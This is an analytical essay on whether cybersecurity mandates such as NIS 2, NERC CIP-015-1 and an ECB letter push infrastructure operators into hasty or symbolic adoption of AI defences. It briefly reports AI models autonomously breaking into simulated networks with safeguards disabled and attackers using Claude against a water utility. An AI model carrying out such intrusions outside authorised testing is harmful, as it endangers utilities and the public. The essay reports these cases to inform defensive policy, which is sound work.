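# When regulatory compliance drives hasty adoption of AI tools in critical infrastructure

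## Critical infrastructure, security rules and AI defences

Critical infrastructure consists of systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, security or the economy, such as power, water, banking and hospitals. Governments require the operators of these systems to defend their computers against attackers, and in many cases an auditor checks whether they have done so. Many of the products sold for that defence now use artificial intelligence. A rule meant to improve security might make an operator less secure by hurrying it into adopting an AI tool. The operator could buy quickly to meet a deadline and satisfy the auditor, but end up with a tool that protects little and gives attackers a new way in. Each of these steps is plausible, but it is much less clear how often they occur together.

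### The vocabulary of the rules

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), a general cybersecurity law, covers medium-sized and larger organisations in the sectors it lists. It also covers smaller ones, such as a small water company, if an interruption of their service could significantly affect public safety, public security or public health.

Many operators use operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment such as valves, turbines and switches. For example, a controller might start a pump when the water level in a tank drops. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, also counts building controls, transport systems and the locks on office doors as operational technology. Security measures that are harmless on an office computer can disturb this equipment. A software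 patch may fix a vulnerability but create a greater production or safety risk, so the handbook advises operators to patch during planned outages.

A mandate is a binding requirement from a law, a regulator or a supervisor, such as a city's order that landlords protect tenants from fire. It may take the form of a prescriptive rule, which specifies the measure to take, such as fitting a smoke alarm on every landing. It may instead be an outcome-based rule, which specifies the result and leaves the means open, for example that any sleeping tenant must wake in time to get out. An audit is an examination of whether the stated measures exist and operate, as when an inspector counts the alarms and tests them. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that an organisation or product meets a standard, such as a testing laboratory's mark on the alarm's box.

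Assurance is the broader term for any evidence that justifies confidence in a system. The inspector's form and the laboratory's mark both count. A drill with real smoke at three in the morning would be better evidence than either, but hardly any landlord would agree to one.

### Three kinds of AI defence

An AI defence is a security product that uses machine learning (software that infers patterns from data) or a language model to find, rank or respond to threats. These products differ in what data they read and how much they can do to the network, and both matter when something goes wrong.

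Anomaly detection on network traffic is the most established AI defence. Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) trace the scanning of security logs for anomalies back to the 1990s in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, an account of a workshop with officials, researchers and people from five infrastructure sectors. For network traffic, engineers attach sensors that copy passing messages, often at the boundary between the control network and the office network. During a learning period, the software records which devices exchange messages, how many they send and in what form. It then raises an alert when activity departs from that baseline, for example when an unknown device appears or a controller contacts an outside address.

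A sensor that only monitors network traffic can do little harm to the plant, although Stouffer and colleagues caution that some ways of copying traffic affect performance. Some products also block traffic, so a false alarm can stop a legitimate command. False alarms are a particular problem in plants because behaviour that would look like an intrusion in an office may be routine there. For instance, staff often share logins on control equipment, so the software has trouble distinguishing one person's unusual behaviour from another's normal work.

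Endpoint detection and response (EDR) uses a small program on each computer, called an agent (unrelated to the AI agents discussed below), to record running processes and changes to files and settings. It can therefore catch activity that never crosses the network. LSC's *3.10 Baseline for Security*, technology guidance for US legal-aid offices, recommends EDR because it can also cut an infected computer off from the network before the infection spreads. A lawyer whose laptop is cut off loses an afternoon's work, but if the workstation used to monitor a chemical-dosing pump is cut off, staff can't see what the pump is doing.

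Even a security agent that takes no action uses processor time and memory, which control equipment often lacks. Stouffer and colleagues tell operators to test an agent away from the live plant first. A faulty update to CrowdStrike's security agent crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024.

*Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), a White House budget office memorandum, directed US federal agencies, but not private operators, to speed up their adoption of EDR. Its definition of EDR combines continuous monitoring with "rules-based automated response and analysis capabilities" and does not call for machine learning, which vendors add by choice. A rule can therefore require a category of product without mentioning AI and still lead to the purchase of an AI defence.

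One use of language models, the technology behind chatbots, in security work is triage, which means deciding which alerts deserve a person's attention. An assistant explains an alert when an analyst asks. An agent chooses its own searches through the logs, then closes the alert or passes it to a human. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes an approach between these, in which the model has some freedom within a more fixed procedure. Even an agent with read-only access has real power, because nobody may look again at an alert it has closed.

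*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a trial in which a read-only AI agent correctly sorted six invented alerts, too few to prove much. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder test in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a business network, including a staged attack, and gave the agents 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to the attack. Five common agent designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. Most of the designs failed in the same way. When a search returned no records, the agent usually closed the alert, as if the empty result showed that the activity was harmless.

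The researchers then built a design in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. Using the same underlying model, it missed about seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). All but five of those 225 alerts came from early scouting of a web server, so neither this result nor the earlier, worse ones apply directly to an attack on a turbine.

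AI models are also used to find flaws before attackers do, by reading source code or probing a test copy of a system. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes how researchers at a US national laboratory used the company's model, Claude, to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, in far less time than a human expert would have needed. By June 2026, a wider Anthropic programme had found more than 10,000 high-severity flaws in its partners' code, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026).

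When Anthropic launched a further programme for power, water and transport systems in October, it acknowledged that finding flaws had not yet reduced risk enough (Anthropic, 2026). Sabin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that it is unclear how the participating companies will test and install fixes without disrupting the utilities. Even if a model only writes reports, a hasty repair based on one can harm a plant.

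CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, places predictive models near the sensors and controllers. It places language models further from the machinery, typically in the business network, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology.

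### The suspected chain

The worry about hasty adoption breaks down into five claims, and evidence can bear on each of them separately.

1. The rule prompts a purchase. The operator buys an AI defence because of a mandate, and without the mandate would have bought it later or not at all.
2. The operator makes the purchase for the auditor. It picks a tool that meets the wording of the requirement and gives little thought to the protection the requirement was meant to bring, a habit known as box-ticking.
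3. The auditor does not notice. The examination finds the tool in place and records the requirement as met.
4. The tool works poorly, or nobody can judge it. It misses attacks or swamps the staff with false alarms, or it is opaque, so that its users cannot tell why it decided as it did or how well it works on their own systems.
5. The tool adds attack surface. It creates points at which an attacker can enter or influence the operator's systems.

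The last two claims describe the damage, and the others explain why nobody prevents it. The net effect on security is what the tool catches, minus what the same money and staff would have achieved elsewhere, minus what attackers gain from the tool's presence. A useless tool with no security holes can therefore leave an operator worse off if buying it meant postponing a less novel but more effective measure, such as separating the control network from the office network. An excellent tool can be well worth having even if it adds some attack surface.

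Any of the five can fail. Rules may, for example, discourage purchases of AI tools rather than prompt them. Participants in a workshop that Crichton and colleagues organised listed compliance, liability and regulatory requirements among the barriers to operators adopting AI, alongside shortages of money and skilled staff. The evidence to look for is the text of the rules and dated records of purchases, because an operator that had anomaly detection before a mandate did not buy it in response.

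Motives are harder to document, since few managers will tell an interviewer that they bought a product for show. There are also honest reasons for haste. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, recounts how an attacker who had broken into the office systems of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, used Claude to explore its network and identify an industrial gateway. Such an attack gives managers a reason to buy AI defences even without regulatory pressure. Crichton and colleagues themselves argue that small operators should not fall behind in AI for cyber defence. Some of Alspach's sources see a particular benefit for rare control systems, whose market was always too small for anyone to write a tailored defence, though several of these sources work for firms that sell security services.

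Crichton and colleagues describe a "compliance culture" among heavily regulated operators. The requirements these operators face tend to have yes-or-no answers, while an AI model's output is probabilistic. An operator whose tool misses two attacks in five would still get a yes when an auditor asks whether it has threat detection. The CISA guidance warns that the difficulty of tracing AI decisions can complicate audits. An auditor who cannot follow a tool's reasoning might approve it anyway or might refuse to accept it. Comparing what auditors approved with what attackers later did would settle the matter.

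Performance is the easiest claim to test experimentally, and Tsegai and colleagues found mixed support for it. The common designs performed poorly, but a better design using the same model performed well, so a buyer who knows only which model a product uses knows very little about how it will perform.

The attack surface depends heavily on how the operator connects the AI tool. CISA and its partners warn that AI can introduce new attack paths open to the internet, and they recommend that the plant push data out to the tool without giving it standing access back in. They also advise operators to consider first whether an established product without AI would meet the need. This guidance is voluntary. Evidence of actual harm would come from incident records and the published flaws of security products.

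If the five claims were independent and each held in seven cases out of ten, all five would hold in about one case in six (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17). They are probably linked, however, because an operator that buys in a hurry to satisfy an auditor is also the most likely to skip the trial period and connect the tool carelessly. The true figure for such an operator would therefore be higher, though no one has measured it.

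## How security rules lead operators to AI tools

A rule can hurry an operator into buying an AI defence only if the people behind the rule want operators to move quickly. Many of them currently do, with good reason.

### Why regulators want speed

When somebody discovers a flaw in a widely used program, the vendor writes a patch and operators install it while attackers try to exploit the flaw. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) reports that the time between discovery and exploitation has shrunk from weeks to minutes. The paper comes from the Financial Stability Institute, the arm of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors. It gives no measurement to support "minutes", which probably describes the fastest cases and not the typical one.

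The figures they take from industry reports are firmer. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting security flaws and 13% with attackers abusing login details, the first time that flaws were the most common way in. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA defines as critical, down from 38% the year before. CrowdStrike, which sells security products, reported that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another. An operator whose staff read the alerts each morning would usually find out too late to stop that.

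The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, added a more dramatic reason on 1 December 2026. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls than its earlier test networks and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the network had taken five months to design, build and secure.

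AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results don't show what the public could do with the product on sale. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing security team matters most for judging AI defences, because the test gave detection tools no chance to catch an intruder in the act. The test is strong evidence that attackers are getting better, but it doesn't show whether an AI defence would have stopped them.

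Zero Energy also simulates a company network, not a plant. Crisanto and colleagues describe an earlier AISI simulation in which the attacker must move from ordinary computers into a power plant's control systems and disrupt the plant's cooling. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded in three of ten attempts, again with no defenders.

Attacks outside the laboratory have been less exotic. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that it noted none of the weaknesses were new. Three weeks before that announcement, experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in flaws that vendors were finding, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months,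 warns cyber chief*. Crisanto and colleagues describe a single attacker who used two commercial AI models to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Patching, changing passwords, separating networks and endpoint detection could have dealt with many of the weaknesses.

So operators have good reason to hurry, but mostly with ordinary security work, which a regulator can demand without mentioning AI. The pressure extends to AI defences when officials recommend them by name, when a rule sets a task that staff can hardly do by hand, or when a supervisor sets a deadline.

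### Recommendations that name AI

The EU's NIS 2 Directive requires member states to pass laws, and those laws bind operators. The directive opens with 144 recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain its aims. Courts use recitals to interpret the directive's articles, but a recital alone cannot oblige an operator to do anything.

Recitals 51 and 89 of the NIS 2 Directive both mention AI. In recital 51, which *NIS 2 Directive, Preamble 51-60* reproduces, the legislators want member states to "encourage the use of any innovative technology, including artificial intelligence" that could improve the detection and prevention of attacks. This request is addressed to governments, not operators, and a government could meet it by funding research. Most of the rest of the recital covers research, sharing data to train such tools, and data protection law.

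Recital 89 lists basic practices such as software updates, network segmentation and staff training, then calls on operators to evaluate their own capabilities and, "where appropriate", to add technologies like AI or machine learning. The binding measures are in Article 21, which covers ten areas, including incident handling, backups, supply chains and multi-factor authentication, but not AI. Article 21 does require operators to take the state of the art into account, and a vendor could use that to argue for AI tools.

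Darktrace, a company that sells AI defences, quotes both recitals in its marketing. In *Implications of NIS2 on cybersecurity and AI*, which predates the October 2024 deadline for national laws, Allen concedes that AI "is not an outright requirement within NIS2". Allen suggests that legislators might have made it one if they had been writing after ChatGPT arrived, and expects that many governments may use the recitals to push for AI or even require it. The article also quotes recital 57, on "active cyber protection", and presents Darktrace's technology as exactly what delivers it. Recital 57 doesn't mention AI, and its examples include governments offering operators free detection tools and self-service checks.

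Nothing in the article is false, and it keeps the words "where appropriate" when quoting recital 89, but it omits the basic practices the recital also lists. A busy manager who knew the directive only from this article could easily conclude that buying AI was the natural way to comply. One vendor's web page can't show that anybody bought anything for that reason, but it does show how a mild recommendation to governments can reach a buyer as something closer to an instruction. Whether national laws later went as far as Allen predicted has to be checked country by country.

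The FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, addressed firms directly in a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury on 15 May 2026. Most of the statement covers boards' understanding of the risks, faster fixes, suppliers, access controls and recovery. One sentence adds that firms "should consider adopting automated and AI-enabled defences" to match the speed of AI-driven attacks.

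"Should consider" is a light duty. A bank that considers AI defences and rejects them for sound reasons has done what the authorities asked, and they say in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. In the main text, though, the FCA and its partners judge that firms "should be taking active steps" in each of these areas. A compliance officer who reads both will want an answer ready in case a supervisor asks about AI. A file note with reasons for waiting is a good answer, but buying a product is easier to defend in a meeting.

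The UK's own technical experts have been less keen on quick adoption. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He expected automated defences to struggle to keep pace.

Crisanto and colleagues compared how financial authorities in eleven jurisdictions, from Australia to the United States, responded to the new models. They found that the authorities were mostly reinforcing existing rules on cyber risk rather than writing new ones about AI. They write that firms "may not be required" to adopt the most advanced models for their defence, though they may need to consider where such defences fit. But authorities increasingly want established tasks done with AI support. The European Central Bank, for example, has publicly asked banks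 to use existing AI tools to search for flaws, even minor ones. Crisanto and colleagues warn that firms that neglected the basics shouldn't expect AI defences to compensate.

### Tasks that are hard to do by hand

A rule that never mentions AI may drive AI adoption more strongly than one that recommends it. The White House memorandum on endpoint detection was such a rule for federal agencies, and a newer one applies to the North American electricity grid.

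In June 2025 FERC, the US energy regulator, approved CIP-015-1, a standard drafted by NERC, the body that writes reliability rules for the grid. Earlier standards in the series concentrated on who and what may cross the boundary of a control network. CIP-015-1 requires monitoring inside the boundary as well. FERC had asked for this in January 2023, partly because of the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid in a trusted software update and so did not need to break through the boundary. The standard covers the most important control centres, as well as other significant sites, such as large substations and power plants, if their networks connect to the outside. It does not cover smaller sites.

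Requirement R1 of the standard obliges operators to have documented processes for internal monitoring. Going through its three parts shows where an operator would need AI.

Part 1.1 requires data feeds. The operator uses a risk-based rationale to decide which parts of the network to watch, then collects information on the connections, devices and communications there. This takes sensors, switch settings and somebody who knows the plant, and AI has no role in it.

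Part 1.2 requires at least one method of detecting anomalous activity in those feeds. A product that learns a baseline of normal traffic fits this requirement very well, but the standard doesn't specify a method, and control networks are unusually predictable. Suppose a substation has 40 devices. Of the 780 possible pairs, perhaps 60 ever need to communicate. An engineer can list those 60 and set simple software to raise an alert whenever any other pair exchanges a message. The list needs no learning period, and an auditor can read it.

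A list like that can miss an intruder who takes over the engineers' own workstation and sends harmful commands along a permitted path. Further rules about which commands are legitimate, and when, would catch some of this. A learned baseline might catch more, such as a legitimate command sent at an odd time or in an odd order. But if the intruder was already inside during the learning period, the software may have learned the intruder's habits as normal. Choosing between the two methods is an engineering question whose answer varies by site, and either would satisfy the wording of Part 1.2.

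Part 1.3 requires a method of evaluating each anomaly to decide what to do about it, and the labour can be expensive. A utility with 30 sites that each produce 20 alerts a day would have 600 alerts to evaluate. At ten minutes each, they would take 100 hours, the full working day of more than twelve people. A triage agent of the kind that Tsegai and colleagues tested would look very attractive to the manager who has to find those people. The manager could also reduce the number of alerts with better detection rules, or share an outside monitoring service with other utilities.

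The other two requirements oblige operators to retain data on anomalies and protect it from tampering, which are storage tasks. Rule-based tools therefore suffice for CIP-015-1, at least on paper, and the standard mentions neither AI nor machine learning. But it creates demand for network monitoring, and many monitoring products learn baselines as a standard feature, so an operator may end up with an AI defence simply by buying an available product.

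FERC approved CIP-015-1 but ordered NERC to extend the monitoring to systems outside the protected boundary that control electronic and physical access, such as login servers and door controllers. An attacker who takes over one of these systems can use it to get inside the boundary. CIP-015-2 is the resulting 2026 extension. It will probably make operators somewhat more likely to choose learning software. Activity on a login server depends on people, who are less predictable than a controller that polls a pump every two seconds, so a handwritten list of expected connections would need more upkeep.

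Patching is where official deadlines conflict most directly with the speed at which people can work. A 2026 CISA directive, BOD 26-04, gives US federal agencies as little as three days to fix a flaw. Its 2021 predecessor, BOD 22-01, allowed two weeks for most newly found flaws that attackers were already exploiting. In three days, an agency has to find every affected machine, test the fix and install it. Ordinary inventory and patching software does much of this without machine learning, though AI might help prioritize fixes or spot a patch that would break something.

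BOD 26-04 binds only federal agencies. Some of those agencies run dams and air traffic control, but a private water company doesn't have to follow the directive. Many plants couldn't comply anyway if they followed NIST's advice to wait for planned outages, which may be months apart. The expected pace in finance is similar, though there is no binding limit. Crisanto and colleagues report that a joint group of British authorities and financial firms issued voluntary guidance in June that anticipates fixes in days, and sometimes hours, where they used to take weeks.

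### The ECB's deadline

Of the official texts discussed here, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) comes closest to setting a deadline for AI defences. Claudia Buch, who chairs the Supervisory Board of the European Central Bank (ECB), sent this letter on 7 July 2026 to the chief executives of the largest euro-area banks, which the ECB supervises directly. She asked every bank to assess the changing threat and submit an action plan by 31 October, 116 days later. The plan had to give particular attention, in the short term, to patching at scale, suppliers, and measures that "enhance monitoring, detection and AI-enabled defensive capabilities".

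The annex is more limited than the letter. The only action listed under its heading on AI-enabled capabilities is stronger monitoring of logs, network traffic and other signs of intrusion. Banks did this long before current AI tools existed, and a bank could complete this part of its plan without using AI.

Where the annex mentions AI tools, it attaches conditions. A bank may use them to complement its scanning for flaws, where appropriate, provided that it first thoroughly assesses the benefits and risks and then keeps adequate safeguards, human oversight and robust risk management in place. In the part on long-term improvements, Buch writes that AI defences can help banks keep pace with AI-enabled attacks, given appropriate governance, validation and human oversight. Buch also asks management in the annex to check whether budget and staff are sufficient for AI-enabled defence, among other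 things. The specific actions in the annex are all for the bank's consideration only.

A bank that respected these conditions would not make the purchase the hypothesis describes, because it would assess first, validate the tool, and keep a person in charge. But the plan had a deadline and the assessment did not, so a bank with no AI defence in July could comply either by planning to evaluate products during 2027 or by naming a product immediately. Naming a product probably looks more like progress to a board, and perhaps to a supervisor with many plans to read.

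The ECB intends to compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. This could help if it points out vague or hasty purchases. But cautious banks could also learn that they are unusual and feel pressure to follow the others, since few banks want to stand out to their supervisor.

The ECB also moved its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to inspections case by case. This gives banks' security staff more time for a proper assessment, but supervisors will wait five months longer for one of their regular sources of information while banks may be installing new tools. Other checks continue, including the threat-led penetration tests (authorised simulated attacks on live systems) that the EU's financial resilience law, DORA, requires of the more important institutions.

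### How much haste the rules create

None of these rules explicitly requires operators to use AI. Recital 89 comes closest among the legal texts, but it is not binding and has an escape clause. In practice, the ECB's letter is the closest to a requirement, because the supervisor will follow up on the plan it requested.

The deadlines, taken one at a time, do not force a hasty purchase either. CIP-015-1 took effect in October 2025 and gives control centres three years to comply and the other covered sites five. Counting from FERC's first order, control centres will have had more than five and a half years' notice by October 2028. That is long enough to run two rival products on the same network for a full year, including the summer peak and winter storms, before choosing one. The ECB allowed only 116 days, but it required a document by then, not a new tool. BOD 26-04 also sets short deadlines,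 but it requires patching and applies to federal agencies.

The hypothesis depends on a binding rule that gives private operators a short deadline to adopt an AI defence, and none of the rules above does this. They could still lead to haste. An operator might ignore a generous deadline for two and a half years and then rush, or a plan might become a commitment once a board has approved it and a supervisor has it on file. In both cases, however, most of the haste would come from the operator's own conduct, and a longer deadline would do little to reduce it.

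### What operators report about motive and pace

For several years, Bridewell, a British firm that sells security services, has asked security leaders what drives their security programmes. The 2026 survey covers 600 people across 13 sectors of UK infrastructure. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: Regulation Drives Cyber Spending for Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, 35% of them named regulatory requirements as the main influence, up from 26% in 2025. That rise is too large to be chance if the two samples were of similar size. The rise since 2024, when the figure was 29%, is smaller. Sam Thornton, Bridewell's chief operating officer, called 35% "still fairly low".

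The same survey found that 36% of organisations already use AI to automate their response to incidents and 35% use it to hunt for threats. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't break these figures down by whether organisations put regulation first, so the organisations that do and those that automate with AI could overlap almost completely or not at all. Even if the two were unrelated, about 13% of organisations would fall into both groups (0.35 × 0.36). The question about regulation also covered security programmes in general, so a respondent who answered "regulation" may have been thinking of backups rather than AI.

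Incidents also increase spending. Among respondents, 93% reported an incident in the past year, and 36% said that incidents had led to bigger security budgets. This supports a rival explanation, that operators buy AI tools in response to attacks rather than rules.

Bridewell's executives offer some testimony of haste. Anthony Young, its chief executive, compared AI to the early days of cloud computing and warned that organisations often implement it faster than the controls that should secure it. He also told Infosecurity Magazine that compliance on paper doesn't automatically produce resilience. These are his impressions from seeing many clients, and he also sells help with the problem. Martin Riley, the chief technology officer, said at the same event that anyone who wasn't using AI for detection and response was falling behind the attackers. Riley's remark gave managers a reason to buy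 quickly and Young's gave them a reason to slow down, but neither reason was a legal one.

Evidence from Australia points more clearly to slow adoption. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at CSIRO, the national science agency, describes operators' formal adoption of advanced AI as cautious and tightly controlled. That description comes from the study's background, which relies on security guidance and earlier writing, and not from its interviews. The interviews, held between December 2025 and April 2026 with 32 executives and managers at 27 communications, energy and water operators, concerned the use of AI tools without official approval.

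The interviews help explain why official adoption would be slow. One participant said an operator that plans five years at a time is "not nimble enough" to use tools that have only just appeared. Another said a four-year regulatory cycle makes an operator miss opportunities it did not budget for at the start. Regulation slows adoption here because a utility whose regulator sets its prices often has to justify its spending years ahead, so a tool that was unknown when the budget was drawn up has to wait for the next one. The interviewees also mentioned the cost of approved tools and their organisations' shaky understanding of AI.

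Interviewees at all but one of the 27 organisations reported that employees were already using public AI tools without approval, and one put the share at "close to 80 or 90% of people". The exception had blocked such tools early. Employees mostly used the tools to draft, summarise and look things up, and sometimes to code. Nobody reported unapproved AI agents. These are senior people's accounts of their subordinates, so they could be too high or too low, but so many managers are unlikely to have volunteered an embarrassing fact that wasn't true.

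Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied general AI tools rather than security products, but some of what they heard plausibly applies to both. Several participants complained that vendors were switching on AI features in software the operator already owned, without prior assessment, which left security teams "on the backfoot". Suppose a grid operator buys a rule-based monitoring product in 2027 to satisfy CIP-015-1, and the vendor adds a language-model assistant in an update a year later. The operator then has an AI defence that no rule required and nobody chose, so its adoption was hasty even though the purchase was careful. An assurance regime that examines tools only when operators buy them would miss the assistant.

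Some administrators with wide privileges also installed tools without seeking approval. However, operators did follow official advice on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, the only system that every organisation had explicitly blocked, which they did after the Australian government advised it. Operators can therefore act together on government advice, but in the one case that the interviews document, the advice was to use less AI.

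The evidence supports only a weaker form of the first claim in the chain, that a mandate prompts the purchase of an AI defence. Rules drive security spending at a substantial minority of operators, and a standard like CIP-015-1 steers some of the money towards product categories in which machine learning is common. But there is no direct evidence of an operator that bought an AI defence because of a mandate and would otherwise have bought it later or not at all. The limited evidence on pace suggests that AI reaches operators quickly through employees and software updates, and slowly through the official purchases that a mandate would affect.

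The claim remains most plausible for the large banks, which had to write something about AI-enabled defences by a fixed date. The ECB now has their plans. By comparing them with what each bank had in place in July, it could count how many AI defences first appeared after the letter, and how many of those came with the assessment Buch asked for.

The grid offers an even better test, because CIP-015-1 treats similar sites differently. Control centres must comply by October 2028 and other covered sites by October 2030, while low-impact sites are exempt. If the standard prompts the buying, purchases of monitoring tools should cluster before each deadline at the sites it applies to, with no such pattern at low-impact sites. If fear of attackers or vendors' enthusiasm prompts it, purchases should rise at all sites at about the same time. Records of which products use machine learning, and how long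 each operator tried them out first, would show whether the standard brought in AI and whether it did so in a hurry.

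## Why an operator may comply without becoming safer

Even when a mandate prompts a purchase, the operator still decides what to buy and how much effort to put into running it. Most of the people a breach would harm have no say in those decisions.

### An invented example

Suppose a rule requires a power company to have threat detection. One product costs €1 million a year and satisfies the auditor, but leaves the yearly chance of a breach at 10%. A programme with staff to investigate the alerts costs €3 million a year and cuts that chance to 6%. A breach would cost the company €40 million and society as a whole, including the company, €200 million. All figures are invented.

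The real programme costs €2 million a year more than the cheap product but saves the company an average of only €1.6 million a year (4% of €40 million), so the company buys the cheap product. The same reduction in risk is worth €8 million a year to society as a whole. The table also includes the option of buying nothing and gives all amounts in millions of euros a year.

| Choice | Cost of the measure | Yearly chance of a breach | Expected total for the company | Expected total for everyone |
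|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10% | 4.0 | 20 |
| Cheap product | 1 | 10% | 5.0 | 21 |
| Real programme | 3 | 6% | 5.4 | 15 |

The company would buy nothing without the rule, because that costs it least. The rule leads it to buy the cheap product, which adds €1 million in cost and leaves the public's risk unchanged. The rule is worthwhile only if the company runs the real programme.

The company might even prefer a harmful product. If the cheap product were an AI tool whose own flaws raised the chance of a breach to 10.8%, it would cost the company about €5.3 million in all, slightly less than the real programme. The total cost to everyone, however, would rise to €22.6 million.

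The real programme would be the better buy if a breach cost the company more than €50 million, so a €15 million fine after a breach would be enough to change its decision. A fine of more than €2 million for running a sham programme would also work if auditors recognised one sham in five.

Laws that force companies to disclose breaches may work in a similar way, since bad publicity adds to a company's own losses. Sokol and Wang's *A Review of Empirical Literature in Information Security* cites an estimate that such laws cut identity theft from breaches by 6.1%. Some of that reduction may have come from customers protecting themselves after learning of a breach, without making the companies any safer.

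### How tools end up for show

The manager in the example knows the cheap product is useless and buys it anyway. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation in 1977 that doesn't require such cynicism. They argued that organisations adopt formal structures, such as policies and departments, partly because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. Following the formal rules closely would often disrupt the work, so organisations let daily practice depart from them. A hospital might forbid shared passwords while nurses on a busy ward share one, because logging in and out takes time away from patients.

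In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell explained why organisations in the same field become similar. Regulators make the same demands of them all, and managers who are unsure what works copy their peers. That uncertainty is acute with AI defences, so a bank may well buy the product its rivals bought even if nobody at any of the banks knows how well it works.

Researchers call adoption symbolic when an organisation installs a measure to look legitimate without building it into daily work, and substantive when the measure becomes part of that work. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) compares symbolic adoption to putting up an alarm sticker without installing an alarm. Burglars have told interviewers that such stickers put them off, so a symbolic measure may deter attackers for a while. Angst and colleagues expected the effect to fade as attackers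 learned which organisations had adopted measures only for show.

The remedies also differ, because a fine gives a manager who is knowingly buying a sham a financial reason not to, but has much less effect on one who sincerely believes that the product everyone else has is good enough.

### Symbolic adoption in American hospitals

Angst and colleagues looked for symbolic adoption in American hospitals. The HIPAA Security Rule, the federal rule on protecting patient data, lets each hospital choose its technology, so it is closer to an outcome-based rule than a prescriptive one. The researchers followed between 3,998 and 5,882 hospitals a year from 2005 to 2013, about 80% of all US hospitals. They counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital had, including firewalls, antivirus software, encryption, intrusion detection and fingerprint readers. They also recorded whether each hospital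 had a publicly reported breach in each year and found 938 cases, counting a breach at a hospital chain once for every hospital in the chain.

Such records don't show whether a hospital uses its technology properly. The researchers therefore used a growth mixture model, which assumes a population contains hidden groups with different trends over time and estimates how likely each member is to belong to each group. They specified two groups because their theory predicted two, and two fitted the data better than one or three. In one group, the chance of a breach stayed roughly flat after 2006, and in the other it climbed steeply. They called hospitals in the first group substantive adopters and those in the second symbolic adopters.

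The model estimated that symbolic adopters' yearly chance of a breach was higher than that of substantive adopters by 1.5 percentage points in 2006, 9.2 points in 2009 and 37.8 points in 2013. The last gap is surprisingly large, because only 121 of the 5,882 hospitals (2.1%) had a breach in 2013. Both figures can be right only if at most about one hospital in eighteen was a symbolic adopter. Otherwise, the model overestimates the gap.

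Symbolic adopters tended to be smaller and older, belong to smaller chains and have fewer innovative technologies. Religious hospitals had about twice the odds of being symbolic adopters. For-profit hospitals had roughly 80 times the odds, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true multiple could be six or a thousand. Teaching hospitals had about 85% lower odds, although the researchers had predicted higher odds.

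Angst and colleagues had also expected hospitals with more security technology to have fewer breaches. Instead, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach in 2005, and the association didn't weaken afterwards. Hospitals with more to protect may buy more technology, and better equipped hospitals may notice more of their breaches. Angst and colleagues suggest that well-advertised defences may attract hackers. They also checked whether breaches were prompting the purchases by comparing each year's technology with breaches in earlier and later years, and the results barely changed.

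In the study by Angst and colleagues, more technology didn't go with fewer breaches among either substantive or symbolic adopters, although they write early in the paper that security investments prevented breaches for substantive adopters only. Their coefficients support the weaker claim that the link between technology and breaches strengthened significantly each year among symbolic adopters but not among substantive ones. The link started out much stronger among substantive adopters, and by 2013 an additional technology still went with about 1.7 times the odds of a breach for them, compared with 1.4 times for symbolic adopters.

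Another problem is that the researchers labeled hospitals according to their breach trends, so symbolic adopters had more breaches over time by definition. The labels do have some independent support, because six of the seven hospital characteristics that the theory linked to symbolic adoption predicted group membership in the expected direction. But small, old hospitals may also have little money and outdated computers, and could suffer many breaches however sincerely they used their tools. Counting a chain's breach at every member hospital could also have put dozens of for-profit hospitals on the same trend, which might help explain the enormous for-profit effect.

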